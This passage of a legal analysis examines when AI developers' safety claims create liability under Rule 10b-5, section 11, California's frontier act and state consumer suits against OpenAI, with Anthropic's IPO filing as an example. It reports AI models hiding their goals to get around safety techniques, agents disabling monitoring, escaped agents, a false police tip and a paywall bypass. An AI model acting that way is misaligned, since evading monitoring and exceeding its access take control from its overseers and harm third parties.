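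OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk comes with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored the California bill, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

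OpenAI seems to have a reasonable defence to a charge of making a false statement, because its system card explained how it read the rule and so made clear what it was claiming to have done. But the separate duty to comply with the framework has no good-faith exception. On that charge, a judge would have to decide what the framework required, and could resolve the ambiguity in OpenAI's favour even though OpenAI wrote the text.

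The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan describes the dispute as a possible first test of the act.

### What investors must prove under Rule 10b-5

Investors don't have to wait for a state official. The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A private investor who sues under it has to prove six things:

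- The defendant misstated an important fact, or told a half-truth that misled.
- The defendant meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.
- The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
- The investor relied on it.
- The investor lost money.
- The false statement caused the loss.

Intent is usually the hardest element to prove. Since 1995, investors' complaints have had to state specific facts that support a strong inference of intent, and investors must do this before they can demand the company's documents. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that the inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Larkfield's investors would have a good case on intent if they could show that the chief executive ordered the release without the test and approved the false system card. But they would need to learn this from a journalist, an employee or a regulator.

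Reliance is easier to prove for investors in listed companies. Courts generally presume that the market price reflects important public statements, so an investor who never read the system card can still sue. OpenAI's private investors would not get this presumption and would have to prove that they personally relied on the claim.

Complete silence generally doesn't violate SEC Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the rule's ban on misleading statements, even if the law required disclosure. An AI developer may have told a half-truth if it published a reassuring test result and hid a bad one, but probably not if it published neither.

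### Stricter liability for a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher on companies, but it covers only the registration statement, which includes the prospectus that a company gives investors when it sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue if, when the registration statement took effect, it contained an important false statement or left out something that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them or was careless, or that they relied on the statement.

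The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriting banks can avoid liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably. Under Delaware's duty of oversight, by contrast, the shareholder has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

Section 11 limits buyers' claims in three ways. Buyers must show that their shares came from the registered offering, which becomes difficult once employees start selling older shares. They must sue within a year of when they should have discovered the problem, and no later than three years after the offering. They also can't recover more than the offering price. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, so the theoretical maximum for such a claim is $81.3 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's frontier act.

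The two laws also treat losses differently. Suppose Larkfield's shares trade at $100 in April, fall to $85 when its model attacks the hospitals, and fall to $80 when a newspaper reveals the missing test. Under Rule 10b-5, an investor who bought at $100 has to prove how much of the $20 loss resulted from the false claim. Larkfield would argue that only the last $5 did. The investor would answer that the first $15 counts too, because the missing test was supposed to detect this kind of attack. Courts differ on when to accept that argument.

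If the investor had bought those shares in a public offering, and the prospectus had repeated the false claim, damages under section 11 would start from the full $20. Larkfield would then have to prove how much of the fall had other causes.

### Assurances, opinions and forecasts

Many reassuring statements are too vague to support either kind of case. If a developer tells investors that it takes safety seriously, judges will usually treat the statement as puffery, meaning promotional talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. This is why the SEC lost its claims over SolarWinds' press releases and podcasts but could proceed on the company's description of its password practices.

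Opinions get more protection than facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still lead to liability in three situations:

- The speaker doesn't actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact.
- It leaves out facts about its basis that make it misleading to a reasonable investor.

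The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. Lower courts have often applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5 claims.

Anthropic's 2025 judgment that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible" is an opinion of this kind. If Anthropic made a similar statement to investors, investors who sued could not win just by persuading a jury that the risk was moderate. They might win by proving that nobody had done the analysis, or that the signers had privately thought the risk was high. Proving that a single researcher dissented would probably not be enough, because the Court also said that reasonable investors expect some evidence to weigh against an opinion.

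Investors also have difficulty suing over forecasts. A 1995 law protects a listed company's statements about the future, including its plans, if the company adds specific warnings or the investor can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The law would probably protect Larkfield's promise to test its next model, but it would not protect the company's statement that it had tested the last one. The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, but judges apply a similar, older doctrine to forecasts that come with clear warnings.

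### Safety statements by Boeing, Massey and Vale

Claims about physical safety have led to large securities cases, usually after many people had died.

| Company | What it told investors | What it allegedly knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | The 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies" | An internal review had found a safety issue with MCAS, and Boeing had begun to redesign it | $200 million to the SEC, plus $1 million from its former chief executive |
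| Massey Energy | Its miners lost working days to injury less often than the industry average | The true injury rate was higher | $265 million settlement with investors |
| Vale | All of its dams had certificates of stability | One dam fell short of international safety standards | $55.9 million settlement with the SEC |

Boeing published its assurance in November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, when investors and airlines wanted to know whether this particular plane was safe. That timing makes the assurance harder to dismiss as puffery than its wording suggests. The SEC's 2022 order also covered Dennis Muilenburg's statements to investors and analysts, after the second crash, that there had been no gaps in the certification process. According to the SEC, he knew of information that suggested otherwise. The agency alleged only negligence, which is enough for some of its charges but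 not for a private suit under Rule 10b-5. Boeing and Muilenburg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Massey's injury rate was easier to test because anyone with the accident records could recalculate it using a standard formula. A federal judge in West Virginia let the investors' case proceed in 2012, two years after the Upper Big Branch explosion.

Prosecutors had less success with a vaguer statement. Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, was criminally charged partly because the company had told investors after the explosion that it did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of the charges about misleading investors but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. The higher standard of proof in criminal cases may explain some of the difference, but a claim about a company's attitude is also much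 harder to disprove than one about its injury rate.

In January 2019, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, killing 270 people. Vale's claim that every dam had a certificate may have been literally true, but the SEC alleged that it misled investors because Vale had manipulated the safety audits behind the certificates. The case is a useful precedent for Illinois, where an AI developer could face a similar one if it advertised a clean audit after hiding evidence from the auditor.

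The closest equivalents in AI would be a false test score, a false count of incidents or a false statement that a named test was complete. The statement "Our models are safe" would usually be a weak basis for a lawsuit, but might not be if the developer made it the week after an accident and knew the accident's cause.

### Anthropic's warnings to investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing of October 26, 2026 devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that misaligned models could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

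These warnings make it hard for a buyer of the shares to claim that Anthropic had presented its business as safe. If a model caused a disaster and the shares collapsed, Anthropic could point to its warning about that possibility. But warnings don't excuse a false statement of fact elsewhere in the filing. A warning in the prospectus that tests can miss dangerous abilities would not protect a developer that falsely claimed to have run the tests.

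A warning can mislead if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million because it had told investors that others might misuse its users' data when it knew they already had. The federal appeals court that covers California later let investors bring similar claims against Alphabet and Facebook. Some other courts read risk warnings as statements only about the future. In 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but then dismissed it without resolving this disagreement.

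Anthropic's filing contains both kinds of statement. It states as fact that the company's models now get around some safety techniques more successfully than before, for example by hiding their goals. It also warns that misbehaviour by models used inside the company "could" lead them to operate outside its intended controls. If Anthropic already knew of a serious case like that when its registration took effect on November 18, and did not disclose it anywhere in the filing, a buyer might argue that the word "could" was misleading.

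A buyer would struggle to base this argument on incidents already in the news. The four nonprofit groups suing the main developers cite press reports from October that an Anthropic model had given a false tip to Philadelphia police and that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get Georgia voting data. Investors could have read both reports before the shares went on sale, and neither incident clearly involved a model working inside Anthropic. The company would face a much greater risk of liability over an important incident it had kept secret.

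Warnings that protect a company from shareholder lawsuits can help other plaintiffs. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, dated two days after Anthropic amended its filing, quotes the warning about insurance as evidence that developers know how dangerous their products are.

### California's and Florida's suits against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's caption cited the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law, but not the frontier act. The Unfair Competition Law has practical advantages over the frontier act for the state, which generally needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove intent or that anyone lost money, and the statement does not have to concern catastrophic risk.

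The complaint asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, counted this way, against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would total $1 million, the frontier act's maximum penalty for a single violation.

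One allegation in the complaint against OpenAI is that the company had made 27 losses of control public but admitted more than 80 to the state, according to Xinhua. If OpenAI never claimed that its public list was complete, the state will have to show that the list still gave a misleading impression.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and has worked constructively with the California Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Attorney General disputes this, alleging in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an official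 with subpoena power could not get enough evidence to check the company's claims before suing.

Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*.

Florida sued OpenAI earlier, on June 1, and named Sam Altman personally. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence (Fortune, 2026). The case concerns harm to ordinary users, including minors, so it may have little bearing on claims of catastrophic risk, but it could help show when a general assurance of safety counts as a deceptive statement to consumers.

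### Employees who report false claims

Most of these cases depend on information from inside the company. California's act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The employee must show that the report contributed to the company's action, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

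The act does not list journalists, the public or outside evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, and legislators removed contractors from the protection before the bill passed. Under federal law, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. They must report a securities violation, so a report about an unsafe model qualifies only if the company misled investors about it.

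A dispute at OpenAI shows why the list of recipients matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on sensitive information.

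The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. But even if Korbak's account is correct, a conversation with METR would not clearly qualify for protection under the California act. This gap is significant because developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators to check their safety claims. Legislators could close it by expanding the act's list of recipients to include evaluators engaged by the developer.

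### Which safety claims are most actionable

The table lists the four kinds of safety claim from most to least actionable for an investor.

| Claim | Investor's case | State's case under a frontier act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a test result | Strong if the figure is false and important | Covered if the test concerns catastrophic risk | Showing that a true figure misled because the company left out a worse one |
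| A statement that the company followed its framework | Strong if the rule was specific | Expressly covered | Agreeing on what the framework required |
| A judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable | Weak, unless the signers disbelieved it or had no real basis for it | Weak if the judgment was honest and reasonable | Finding out what the signers believed and had read |
| A promise about future conduct | Weak, unless the company never meant to keep it | Strong if the promise is in the published framework | For investors, proving the company's original intention |

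Although promises are the least useful claims for investors, they are among the most useful for the state, because a developer that breaks a promise in its published framework commits a violation even if no one lied.

A developer can avoid this liability by withdrawing the promise first. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Critics objected, but a company that openly changes its policy has not necessarily lied about the old one. People who bought shares at the November listing had nine months to learn of the change. California's act requires a large developer to publish and justify an important change to its framework, but not to get permission for it.

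### Whether liability makes companies say less

One objection to these laws is that they punish developers for being specific. A precise test result or a firm commitment gives plaintiffs something to disprove, while a statement like "we take safety seriously" carries very little risk. There is some evidence for this effect outside AI. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), two accounting researchers, found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

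California's suit against OpenAI could have a similar effect. Boone reports that Bonta cited two of the company's own publications: its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers at other developers may conclude it is safer not to publish such findings.

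Supporters of liability can reply that developers aren't free to stay silent. Besides its framework, a large developer in California must publish, with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The law also bans false statements, so a developer can't comply by inventing reassuring results.

This reply is more convincing for new models than for accidents. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of the act's categories require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack that only steals data might therefore not qualify, depending on how the model behaved. The reports developers file are also exempt from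 public-records requests. Much of what the public knows about escaped agents came from disclosures that the act may not have required, and lawsuits are most likely to discourage disclosures of this kind.

Required summaries can also be vague. A developer may comply by writing that it assessed biological risk and found it acceptable, without giving the score or describing the test. Legislators could specify the content, for example by requiring the name of each test, the version of the model tested, the date and the result. They could also reduce penalties for incidents that developers report promptly. Otherwise a developer that discloses a problem early may be worse off than one that waits for someone else to find it.

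Securities law instead encourages companies to disclose bad news, because warning investors in detail gives them a better defence. Anthropic's long list of dangers fits this pattern, although the company had also discussed such risks publicly for years. Liability is therefore more likely to discourage reassurance than warnings about the future. The public loses nothing when a developer drops a reassuring claim it can't support, but it does lose when a developer withholds an accurate test result or incident report because its lawyers fear how a plaintiff might use it.
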